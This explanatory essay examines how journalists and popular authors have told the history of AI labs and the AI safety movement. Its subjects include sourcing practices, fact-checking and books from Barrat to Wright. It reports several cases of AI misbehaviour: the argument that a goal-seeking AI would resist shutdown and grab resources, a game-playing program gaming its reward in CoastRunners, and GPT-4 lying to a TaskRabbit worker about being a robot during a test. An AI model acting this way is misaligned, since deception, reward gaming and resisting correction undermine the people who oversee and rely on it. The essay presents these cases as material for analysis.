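# How journalists have told the history of AI labs and the AI safety movement

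## What are these histories, and what should a reader know before opening one?

Most of what the public knows about the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence comes from journalists, popular authors and documentary filmmakers. Their works mostly cover three companies: DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google has owned since 2014; OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff and makes the Claude models. They also cover the AI safety movement, meaning the researchers, funders, writers and campaigners who try to prevent serious harm, including catastrophe, from advanced AI. The works date from 2013 onwards and include reported books, biographies, long magazine profiles, newspaper investigations and documentary films.

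These forms draw on one another. Karen Hao drew *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, from seven years of reporting for MIT Technology Review, The Wall Street Journal and The Atlantic, according to *Decolonizing the Future*, a podcast interview with her (Hendrix, 2025). Keach Hagey, who wrote *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, is a Wall Street Journal reporter. A story may therefore appear first in an article and later in a book, and the book does not confirm the article if both rely on the same interviews.

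Academic historians usually work from archives that other scholars can visit, cite a document for each claim and send the manuscript to reviewers. But AI companies keep their emails and board minutes private, so until a lawsuit forces some of these into the open, reporters depend on people who were present and are willing to talk. Memoirists were present themselves, but they saw events from only one position and have a reputation to protect. Reporters can compare several people's memories, though many of those people still have jobs, shares or grudges in the industry. When reading any of these works, it helps to keep asking how the author knows what they claim.

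### The events

The recent books and films narrate largely the same events:

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **2014:** Google buys DeepMind.
- **2015:** Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launch OpenAI as a nonprofit.
- **2019:** OpenAI sets up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invests in it.
- **2020 to 2021:** Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues leave OpenAI and start Anthropic.
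- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board removes Altman as chief executive. He returns within days.
- **May 2026:** Musk loses his lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic lists its shares on the stock market.

Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman in a lawsuit of abandoning the nonprofit mission and enriching themselves. They disputed this and argued that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that after a three-week trial, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's advisory finding and dismissed the claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The 2026 verdict is easy to misread because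 the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, which Michigan Public (2026) described as the question at the heart of the case. The verdict therefore leaves the rival accounts of OpenAI's early years about where they were. The testimony is more useful, because Musk, Altman, Brockman and two former board members answered questions under oath about events that earlier authors could learn about only through interviews.

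People with large stakes in AI labs have reason to care how an author describes them, and so do the rivals and former colleagues who serve as sources for the same books. When Anthropic went public, it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and by the end of the first day the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Brockman disclosed at the Musk trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

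### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a system that matches or outdoes people at almost any intellectual task, though definitions vary by lab. OpenAI defines it as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *Book Review*, Transformer's assessment of Hagey and Hao. Ortutay's news report describes AGI more loosely as a better-than-human form of AI. A system could meet OpenAI's definition by outperforming people at most paid work and still fall short of the best human scientists, so when a book reports that someone thought AGI was five years away, the reader needs to know what that person meant by AGI.

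The *alignment problem* is the problem of making an AI system do what its makers or users intend. It is hard because developers train a system on examples and scores instead of writing out its behaviour, so the system may learn to score well without doing what they wanted. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the safety movement considers badly aligned AI an existential risk.

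Two communities appear in nearly every account. *Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and it has been a major funder of AI safety work. The *rationalists* are the online and Bay Area community that grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI risk. The two overlap, and people from both have worked at the labs, funded them or sat on their boards. Writers sometimes treat these labels as enough to explain an event. When the OpenAI board fired Altman in 2023, one of the first rumours, according to Transformer, was that effective altruists had plotted it.

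### Who is speaking, and on what terms

Reporters and their sources should agree on terms before an interview. *On the record* means the reporter may print the words with the speaker's name. *On background* means the reporter may publish the information under conditions negotiated with the source, usually without the name or exact title. NBCU Academy's *On the Record, Off the Record Explained by Chuck Todd* gives "a source familiar with the plans" as a typical attribution. *On deep background* means the reporter may use the information but not attribute it to anyone. *Off the record* generally means the reporter cannot use it.

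Some people say "off the record" when they mean "on background", according to Oxford University Press's *Levels of Attribution*, a page from a journalism textbook, and reporters and sources do not always agree on what "off the record" forbids. The US State Department's press office says it forbids any use of the information. Some reporters treat the information as a lead and take it to other people who might confirm it, so a person who isn't named in a book's notes may still have shaped the book.

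An *anonymous source* is someone whose name the reporter knows but does not print. Lab employees may want anonymity because they have signed confidentiality agreements or own shares in the company they are describing. News agencies have strict rules for using such sources. The Associated Press's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* allows anonymity only for information that is vital to the story and that the reporter cannot get any other way, not for opinion or speculation. The source must be reliable and in a position to know, and a manager must approve. The agency also routinely looks for more than one independent source. The article should describe the source as specifically as possible, give the source's motive where it is relevant, and explain how the reporter got any leaked document.

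Those rules apply to the agency's own staff. A book's author may follow them out of habit or conscience, but no manager has to approve each anonymous source. In a small industry, sources may also not be independent of one another. Two executives who heard about a meeting from the same colleague amount to one source, and a reader who sees only "people familiar with the matter" cannot tell whether this happened.

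### How a scene gets onto the page

Many of the most vivid passages in these works are *reconstructed scenes*, meaning scenes or dialogue that the author did not witness and rebuilt from people's memories or from documents. The reporter interviews the participants separately, asks each of them for messages, calendars or notes from the day, compares their versions, and calls back the people who disagree. The reporter then writes it all up as one continuous narrative, in which a line of dialogue from a saved message looks the same as one that somebody recalled two years later.

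Hagey's book, for example, reports what Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the board member Helen Toner about Altman. In Transformer's retelling, Murati "supposedly" told Toner this. That caution is sensible because the account could come from Murati, from Toner, from a note by either of them, or from someone who heard about the conversation later, and these sources are not equally trustworthy.

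Careful authors try to verify their scenes. Sarah Carr, an education reporter who wrote a book about schools in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, described her method in *The perils of publishing without a fact-checking net* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2019). She typed up notes at the end of long days with the people in the book, later went over scenes with them to see whether their memories matched the notes, and sent them long emails to check paraphrases. Without such notes, a journalist reconstructing a boardroom scene at OpenAI has to compare one participant's memory with another's, unless a document survives.

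Readers can learn from the author's note and endnotes what kind of evidence supports a scene. In a good author's note, the writer explains what quotation marks mean in the book (words from a recording or document, or words that someone remembered) and whether the main subject cooperated. The writer may also warn that a person who speaks in a scene was not necessarily the source for it. Endnotes are most helpful for claims based on articles, court filings or published papers, because readers can look those up. For interviews, they often record only that the interview took place.

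Hendrix's summary of Hao's disclosures lists about 300 interviews with around 260 people, along with correspondence and documents. Ninety of those people worked or had worked at OpenAI, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Altman would not speak to Hao. With this many sources, the book is unlikely to rest on a handful of disgruntled people, but readers cannot tell from such a statement which of the 260 vouches for a particular conversation.

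### Who checks the facts

Readers often assume that a hardback from a large publisher has passed stricter checks than a magazine article. Usually the reverse is true.

The New Yorker has the best-known checking department. Peter Canby, who then ran it, explained its methods in CJR's *The New Yorker's chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017). Checking became more intrusive after the subject of a Janet Malcolm article disputed quotations in it and the case reached the US Supreme Court, whose opinion made magazines more responsible for the quotations they print. Writers began giving the checkers their notes, tapes and transcripts. The checkers also try to speak to everyone an article mentions, quoted or not. They tell people the substance of their quotations but don't read them out word for word, because that invites people to rewrite them. For a 17,000-word article on an Iraqi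 SWAT team, two checkers called 42 people, some of whom were in combat at the time. For a 30,000-word article on the Church of Scientology, one checker worked for six months and the magazine sent the church 938 questions.

Most newspapers and digital outlets rely on the reporter and editors to check facts, because daily deadlines leave no time for separate checkers. Book publishers have the time, but the 2019 CJR article explains that checking has never been part of their editing process. Publishers spend most of their money on advances to authors, and leaving accuracy to the author also protects them legally. They do provide copyediting and a lawyer's review for possible defamation. Chris Parris-Lamb, a literary agent, also gave CJR a commercial explanation: people subscribe to The New Yorker and hold the magazine to account, whereas few readers could name their favourite writer's publisher.

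Authors who want a check therefore arrange and pay for it themselves, and the extent of the checking varies widely. Carr paid an assistant a few hundred dollars for perhaps five to ten hours. Evan Osnos, a New Yorker writer, hired a Chinese-speaking reporter to check the parts of a book on China that had not already gone through the magazine, and gave the reporter a footnoted manuscript and contact details for the people in it. The science journalist Charles C. Mann sent sections of a book to some 25 experts, one of whom noticed that he had called a plant's ovule an ovary. A full outside check now costs $7,000 to $10,000 or more, according to New York Magazine's *Nonfiction Book Publishers Aren't Remotely Ready for AI*, which is a large part of a modest advance.

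Some books do get checked. *How Book Publishers Can Combat Misinformation* (Publishers Weekly, 2024) reports that professional checkers vetted Barbara McQuade's *Attack from Within*, a book on disinformation, and that her editor went through 1,117 citations with her page by page. By 2019, a few editors at major houses had begun to build checking into their process, according to History News Network's *Naomi Wolf's Book "Outrages" Sparks Debate Over Whether Publishers Should Take Responsibility*. But the practice has not spread far. In May 2026, The New York Times reported that Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth* contained more than half a dozen misattributed or fake quotations, apparently produced by AI. Rosenbaum said he had used AI as a research partner but that it had never written a page of the book. An editor at a major house told New York Magazine that superiors had refused even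 to hire freelance checkers because that would shift responsibility onto the publisher.

Among the histories of the AI labs, a magazine profile may therefore have been checked more strictly than a book about the same person, and a book chapter that first ran in a magazine may be more reliable than the chapter after it. Readers can look for a fact-checker's name in the acknowledgements. But even the best checker has to ask the same few people what happened in a closed meeting, and will often get the same conflicting answers as the author.

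Checking the facts also can't settle how to interpret them. Mann warned of pieces in which "every sentence is right but the whole thing is wrong". In histories of AI, the most disputed interpretation is why people call the technology dangerous. Authors present that concern in three main ways. The *sincere* framing treats it as honest worry, which may be right or mistaken. The *hype* framing treats it as marketing or self-interest: talk of immense danger advertises immense power, or helps a company win over lawmakers. The *ideology* framing treats it as the product of a belief system, as when Hao speaks of "quasi-religious movements" within Silicon Valley in Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*. An author can combine these framings, since a founder may believe a warning and also profit from it.

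## How did the first popular books explain AI risk and the alignment problem?

Between 2013 and 2019, four writers explained AI risk to general readers: the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, the New Yorker staff writer Raffi Khatchadourian, the futurist Martin Ford, and the British science journalist Tom Chivers. ChatGPT did not exist yet, nor did any system that could have threatened people in the way they described, so they had few events to report and mostly covered an argument and what experts thought of it. To judge their work, it helps to know which experts they asked and whether they took the objections seriously.

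### From a chess program to extinction

In *Our Final Invention* (2013), Barrat warned that artificial general intelligence could end the human era. He travelled to interview AI researchers and analysts, and wrote at length about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), according to a review on Scientific American's blog network. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI to work on AI risk. Barrat took his core argument from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus explained in a 2013 New Yorker article.

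The argument starts with a harmless goal. Suppose programmers tell a very capable system to win at chess. More computing power would help it find better moves, so it has a reason to acquire computers, energy and money. It can't win games while it is switched off, so it also has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruptions, so nobody has to program greed or fear into the system. If the system can also improve its own code, each version may be better at making the next. The statistician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. It would leave people competing for resources with a system far more intelligent than they are.

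Marcus thought Barrat had made a strong case for being at least a little worried, but objected that chess computers such as IBM's Deep Blue had never tried to acquire resources. That objection is weaker than it looks, because Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, while Omohundro's claim is about systems that understand the wider world and can act in it. But nobody had such a system in 2013, so Barrat couldn't point to any example of the behaviour he predicted.

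He was impatient with people who disagreed. A review of the book quotes him as writing that "knowledgeable experts who did not question AI's safety at all were suffering from delusions". The Bayesian Investor Blog (2014) found him "insufficiently curious" about why so many AI experts disagreed, and predicted that he would change few minds. That lack of curiosity is a serious weakness in a reporter, since most AI researchers at the time, as Scientific American's reviewer acknowledged, dismissed the idea of an AI takeover.

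Other reviewers were warmer. Ronald Bailey, in *Is Skynet inevitable?*, called the book terrific. The Scientific American reviewer praised the interviews but said only about half a chapter covered what anyone could do about the danger. So few people worked on AI risk in 2013 that some of the book's reviewers were involved in the field it described. The Scientific American reviewer disclosed knowing Barrat, advising MIRI without pay and having research cited in the book.

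### Giving the sceptics room

Two years later, *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) profiled Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller in 2014. Khatchadourian spent time at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and interviewed colleagues, a friend from graduate school and about a dozen scientists. Bostrom hesitated to let him watch discussions there but eventually allowed him into one.

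Like Barrat, Khatchadourian explained how a system with a harmless goal might gather resources and prevent people from turning it off. He also explained why Bostrom thinks even a small risk of extinction deserves a great deal of attention. Extinction would prevent all future lives, so a tiny reduction in its probability could be worth more than helping everyone alive today. Khatchadourian cited a calculation in which Bostrom assumes a 1% chance of a future with trillions of digital minds. On that assumption, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of 1% would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

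The calculation doesn't work with the article's numbers. The two probabilities multiply to 10⁻²², and the claimed benefit is 10²⁰ lives, so the future would have to contain about 10⁴² lives. Trillions is closer to 10¹². Bostrom's academic papers do use astronomically large populations, but the magazine seems to have dropped them when it shortened the argument. A reader who takes the passage at face value can't tell that the conclusion depends almost entirely on how many future people one assumes will exist.

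Khatchadourian gave the sceptics much more space than Barrat did, and quoted them by name. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford said that AI was "eons away". Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, considered the whole debate a form of religion. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had called the fear a "Frankenstein complex", but told Khatchadourian that much of the disagreement was about timing. He said that nobody responsible would expect anything remotely like AI within five to ten years, seven years before ChatGPT came out.

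Khatchadourian also described a sceptic's forecast that had already failed. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at MIT, predicted that computers would need at least twenty more years to describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a system that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio answered that the system was only associating objects with words and did not understand what it saw. The episode is good evidence that experts could badly misjudge the pace of progress, though it does little to show whether advanced AI would be dangerous.

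The profile is also an early history of the AI safety movement. In the 1990s Bostrom joined an online group of transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. AI researchers mostly ignored them. When Eric Horvitz of Microsoft convened researchers at Asilomar, California, to discuss long-term risks, most of them doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Bart Selman, a co-organiser, remembered the mood as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". Neural networks, which are programs loosely inspired by the brain that learn from examples, then began to beat older methods at recognising speech and images. In 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial".

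Khatchadourian's firsthand account of a conversation at the Royal Society in London is especially useful to historians. He heard Bostrom talking to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google. Hinton expected governments to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton did not expect the field to reach its goal before 2070.

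The safety movement liked the article, even though Khatchadourian called parts of Bostrom's book so speculative that they were hard to take seriously. Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, recommended the article on the website of the Future of Life Institute, an existential risk group whose scientific advisory board included Bostrom.

Hinton also appears in *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), for which Ford interviewed 23 prominent researchers and entrepreneurs. By then Hinton thought that a machine might hold a convincing two-hour conversation in 10 to 100 years, and that nuclear war and engineered viruses were much bigger threats than AI. Five years later he left Google and began warning the public about AI. The two interviews show how much his views changed, which he might not have remembered accurately.

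Ford asked all his interviewees about jobs, the path to AGI and the risks of AI. His publisher recorded, transcribed and edited the conversations, then let the interviewees revise and expand the text. Ford believed this made the book more accurate. It made misquotation unlikely, but it also let interviewees remove anything careless or revealing, so their answers are best read as the positions they wanted on record in 2018.

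Ford included Bostrom to make sure that the alignment problem got fair coverage, though Ford's introduction described the problem as futuristic and speculative. Bostrom used his best-known example, in which an owner tells a system to make paperclips and it eventually turns the planet into them. He said the system would do this without hating anyone, because it would be "very competently pursuing an objective that differs from what we really want".

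Ford then put that argument to Yann LeCun, who was Facebook's chief AI scientist. LeCun rejected it in more detail than any sceptic in Barrat's book had. He said Bostrom assumes that engineers must write down a machine's goals perfectly in advance, whereas people learn most of their values and machines could be trained in a similar way. He compared the worry to fearing, before the engine had been invented, that nobody would manage to invent brakes. He also expected shortages of resources to slow any runaway self-improvement, and thought that people could build a specialised AI to destroy a general one.

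Ford also asked when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI. Eighteen people answered, and five refused. Their mean answer was 2099, although four gave dates of 2040 or earlier. Ford noted that larger surveys usually produced dates between 2040 and 2050. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) focused on this disagreement, contrasting futurist Ray Kurzweil's guess of 2029 with roboticist Rodney Brooks's guess of 2200.

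Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who had received a free copy, liked the book's mix of academics and people from industry. Seven of the 23 people had worked for Google or its parent company, but nobody came from OpenAI or MIRI. A reviewer on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended the book to people entering AI safety because they could learn from it how leading researchers talked about existential risk and what was socially acceptable to say in different circles.

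### A reporter among the rationalists

Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019), the first book-length account of the rationalist community, focuses on the people missing from Ford's book. Its title comes from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need not hate or love you to have another use for your atoms. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, reported in a blog review that October that Chivers talked in person with many leading rationalists, but that Yudkowsky would only answer technical questions, by Skype. Chivers based his history of the community on these conversations and on the enormous amount that its members had published online.

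Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) makes much the same argument about AI as Barrat, but Chivers felt he had to decide for himself whether the rationalists were an unusually nerdy doomsday cult or might be right, partly because he had two young children. In an excerpt published on Marginal Revolution, he concluded that AI was not certain to destroy humanity, but that the risk was too high to ignore. He also credited the rationalists with making existential risk from AI a mainstream subject.

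That credit is only partly deserved. Bostrom's book brought the subject to Elon Musk, Bill Gates and many other readers, and it drew on ideas from the online groups that Chivers described. But Khatchadourian's account of the two conferences suggests that rapid technical progress also persuaded researchers. Aaronson said he had moved closer to the rationalists both because AI safety researchers had started to publish interesting papers and because machine learning had advanced astonishingly fast.

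Chivers reported the accusations against the community, including that it was a cult, and challenged its members with objections. Aaronson admired him for asking whether their ideas were true when most outsiders asked only whether they were strange or offensive. Aaronson predicted that critics would call Chivers too sympathetic to be detached. Aaronson wasn't detached either, since Chivers had written about him in the book and defended him in an old online dispute.

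Reviewers with different loyalties agreed on the book's tone. A rationalist insider on the forum GreaterWrong called it a sympathetic portrayal by a "quasi-outsider", and the dw2blog reviewer found it friendly, fair-minded and occasionally critical. In *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, Steven Poole (2019) called the book "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled" but preferred a new one by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who shares many of the rationalists' worries without belonging to their community.

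### Alignment told as science

Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* (2020) made the subject easier to take seriously. Christian, who had studied computer science and philosophy, interviewed about a hundred people and wrote mainly about experiments researchers had already done. Cade Metz's *Genius Makers*, which came out a few months later, is about the researchers and companies behind neural networks. Christian was more interested in why their systems so often did something other than what people wanted.

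He divided the book into three parts. "Prophecy" covers systems that make predictions, with chapters on representation, fairness and transparency. "Agency" covers systems that learn to act by pursuing rewards. "Normativity" covers attempts to have machines learn what people want by imitating them, inferring their goals or remaining uncertain about those goals.

One of his examples is a boat-racing video game called *CoastRunners*. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, used *reinforcement learning* to train a program to play it. In this method, a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to get more reward. The researchers used the game's score as the reward. They wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it.

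The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered the boat in circles to hit them each time they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. The learning method had worked, but the researchers had rewarded the program for scoring points when they wanted it to race.

Christian explained the same kind of failure with a simulated bicycle. In 1998 the Danish researchers Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm tried to teach a program to ride towards a goal. They gave it a small reward whenever it moved closer, but no penalty when it moved away. It learned to ride in circles, because it earned rewards on the half of each loop that took it towards the goal.

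Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a mathematical remedy the following year. The designer gives every situation *s* a value Φ(*s*), such as how close the bicycle is to the goal. When the program moves from *s* to a new situation *s′*, it receives a bonus of Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). (If the program values later rewards less than immediate ones, the formula includes a discount.) Moving closer earns a bonus, and moving back loses the same amount. The bonuses around a complete loop add to zero, so the program gains nothing by circling. The researchers proved that adding such bonuses never changes which behaviour is best under the original reward.

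However, this doesn't help if the original reward is wrong. In *CoastRunners*, circling in the lagoon was a good way to score points. Part of Christian's answer comes from a 2017 experiment in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind didn't write a reward for the task. Instead, they showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. From about 900 of these choices, a program learned to predict what people would prefer, and the robot practised until it could do the flip. A version of this method later became a main part of how OpenAI trained ChatGPT, which came out two years after Christian's book.

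The chapters on fairness and transparency tell similar stories about systems that people used or nearly used. In the 1990s Rich Caruana trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. A simpler model trained on the same data contained the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was true in the records because doctors sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they recovered well. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent home patients who urgently needed treatment. Caruana could not see what else his neural network had learned, so he advised against using it.

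Christian also wrote about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It has to rely on arrest records, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. In all these cases, the developers trained a system on something they could measure instead of what they cared about. Christian used this shared problem to connect unfair software today with the danger from a far more capable system later, which might also pursue the wrong target and do much more damage.

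### Is it really the same problem?

The connection let Christian illustrate AI risk with documented cases, which Barrat couldn't offer. A reader who found Barrat's spaceship-building chess computer ridiculous could see from the boat going round in circles that the basic difficulty was real. The connection also let Christian introduce researchers working on fairness and privacy and those working on long-term risk to each other's readers. The book won a science communication award from the US National Academies in 2022.

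Bostrom had been uneasy about joining these subjects long before the book came out. When Khatchadourian asked him in 2015 about researchers' growing interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars, he replied, "My fear is that it would swallow up the concerns for the longer term." He conceded that building bridges might be useful. In 2018 he told Ford that trouble starts when people throw the near term and the long term "into the same pot".

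There is a good technical reason for his concern. Caruana could examine the pneumonia model and keep the neural network away from patients, and OpenAI's researchers could stop the game. People who fear extinction expect a superintelligent system to prevent that kind of correction, so learning to repair today's systems by trial and error might not prepare anyone for a system they have to get right the first time.

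Critics who work on present harms, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, made a different complaint in 2023, when they responded to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They argued that AI does harm because of what people and companies choose to do with it, and that speculation about powerful future minds distracts from those choices. They were not writing about Christian, but the objection applies to part of his approach. If a court buys a risk score that treats Black defendants unfairly, the main problem may be that the court wanted a cheap score and the defendants had no say. Calling this misalignment suggests a technical failure to make the machine do what its makers intended, when the makers and their customers may have got what they wanted.

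LeCun's interview with Ford shows that a person can also accept only one half of Christian's story. He agreed that biased data produces biased systems, and thought that bias would be easier to fix in machines than in people, but he did not believe that AI would escape human control.

Christian's cases are strong evidence that developers often reward the wrong thing and may not notice until they test the system, but they aren't evidence that a system will resist correction or could overpower the people trying to correct it. Those claims still depend on Omohundro's argument about goals and resources.

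### Alarm in 2025, explanation in 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out their full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by someone who had debated Yudkowsky for years, divides their case into three claims: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost certainly want something that destroyed humanity as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this will fail.

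The reviewer accepted the first claim, comparing human plans to contain a superintelligence to five-year-olds' plans for a cookie raid, but was unsure about the second. The reviewer also thought Yudkowsky and Soares had barely defended two assumptions the book relies on: that nobody can build a superintelligence that answers questions well without also giving it long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. People who share the general worry disagree about how quickly the danger would arrive, and Asterisk's *More Was Possible* describes the intelligence explosion as probably the most controversial premise among them.

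Yudkowsky and Soares use history mainly for comparisons, citing leaded petrol and Chernobyl as dangers that people played down. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) replied that history is also full of failed predictions of catastrophe, and that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He made that forecast in the 1990s, when he was about 20, and has since asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The reviewer recognised that someone can be wrong repeatedly about doom and still be right the next time. But a list of past disasters can't settle the matter either, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose which ones to include.

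The book is more valuable as a record of what two of the movement's best-known members believed in 2025. Yudkowsky has argued for his position for about two decades, and by 2025 he had fallen out with many people he had persuaded. According to The Argument, those people want to study and monitor AI systems, audit the companies, and support stricter rules if the evidence gets worse. Yudkowsky thinks this is like letting a plane take off while engineers check whether it has a 50% chance of crashing. He and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, with governments tracking every data centre. That proposal is advocacy, and so is the invented story in the middle of the book, in which an AI releases a virus that causes cancer and people then turn to the AI for cures.

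Robert Wright's *The God Test*, published in June 2026, contains much more history of the technology. Wright, a journalist known for books on evolution and religion, wants readers to care about AI, accept that its outcome is uncertain, and support slowing it down and cooperating internationally. Finite Ape's review, also titled *The God Test* and written by a longtime reader with an advance copy, praised the storytelling but disputed several technical claims.

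In one of them, Wright says that a language model found a way "on its own" to connect words with their meanings. Language models represent each word as a long list of numbers, and words with related meanings end up with related lists. The reviewer objects that researchers had planned this. Linguists proposed in the 1950s that a word's meaning can be inferred from the words around it, and later researchers built programs to learn such lists from text. Wright also compares training to evolution by mutation. Evolution keeps random changes that help, whereas in training the computer calculates which way to adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, then adjusts them.

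The reviewer is right about both points of history, and right that "evolution" makes the process sound more mysterious than it is. But the reviewer also concedes that nobody chose the numbers by hand, and that researchers worked out what image-recognition networks had learned only after training them. Developers can design a learning process without knowing everything it will produce, and that is enough to support Wright's uncertainty, even without mutations or machines that discover things by themselves.

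Wright's account of a famous test of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, needs more correction. The model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and lied when the worker asked whether it was a robot. In a passage that Finite Ape quotes, Wright says Microsoft researchers prompted the model to reveal its reasoning, but OpenAI's report on GPT-4 credits the test to the Alignment Research Center, an outside group. The reviewer added that the testers had asked the model to reason aloud within a setup they had built, so the episode doesn't show a model deciding to deceive people unprompted, and the model's stated reasoning may not be what produced the lie.

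Wright supports his policy argument with the Cuban missile crisis, which he thinks Kennedy and Khrushchev resolved because each saw the other's point of view. Finite Ape's reviewer doubts that the comparison applies to AI. Two countries that both give up nuclear weapons may be no worse off, but a company or government that keeps improving its AI after promising to stop can profit from it immediately.

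## How do the books tell the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI?

The early books on AI risk mostly cover the argument about that risk and contain little about the companies building the technology. Cade Metz, a technology correspondent for The New York Times, wrote about those companies in *Genius Makers* (2021), the first full narrative of how Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others competed for the few people who knew how to make neural networks work. Metz interviewed more than 400 people over eight years, according to the Financial Times' review.

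In *The Stories Behind the Rise of AI*, a Weights & Biases podcast interview, Metz explained how he got people at the largest companies to talk. They were hard to reach at first, so for years he collected stories from others, took those stories to the person he wanted to interview, and asked what they could add. This is a sensible way to approach reluctant sources, and it lets people correct stories about themselves. But the second person has heard the first person's version before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

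*Genius Makers* follows many researchers. The computer scientist Victor Norman (2022) named a dozen of them in a review of the book, from Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun to DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg. Metz first covers the decades when neural networks kept disappointing people, then the companies' efforts to hire these researchers, and finally the harms and fears that came with success.

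### The auction

Metz's *Genius Makers* opens with the story of how Hinton sold his services. In the autumn of 2012 Hinton, then a 64-year-old professor in Toronto, and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, published a paper on a neural network that recognised objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. Metz, Weise and colleagues' *Ego, fear and money* (2023) quotes Hinton as saying later, "We did not know how much we were worth." He consulted lawyers and decided to hold an auction.

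Hinton was selling DNNresearch, a company he had set up with the two students a few months earlier. A column from 3M dates the auction to a big AI conference that December and lists four bidders: Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which was still independent. According to Aibrary's *Genius Makers*, a summary of the book, Hinton ran the auction from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. A back injury kept him from sitting down, and the bids arrived by email.

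DeepMind dropped out of the auction early. The others bid $20 million, then $25 million. Microsoft quit when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and quit again. Baidu and Google kept bidding, up to $43 million. At $44 million Hinton and his students stopped the auction, although the bids were still rising, because they wanted to work for Google.

This scene has better support than most in the genre, since Hinton spoke on the record and the Times reporters cite documents for the early bids. It also explains much of what followed. Google had paid nearly $15 million each for three people. The big companies could see that neural networks worked but, in Norman's summary of the book's argument, could not develop them without the leading researchers, of whom there were very few.

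### What DeepMind wanted from Google

DeepMind began with help from the safety movement. Metz and colleagues report that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm invested £1.4 million in the company. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say their institute introduced Hassabis and Legg to DeepMind's first major funder at a conference. Yudkowsky and Soares now look back on this with "ambivalence or regret". The two accounts agree, though Yudkowsky may be the source for both.

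Elon Musk invested too. In 2012 he told Hassabis that a colony on Mars could preserve humanity if something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis replied that a superintelligent machine might be one of the things that went wrong. Musk put $5 million into the company to keep an eye on it, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an excerpt from the biography *Elon Musk*.

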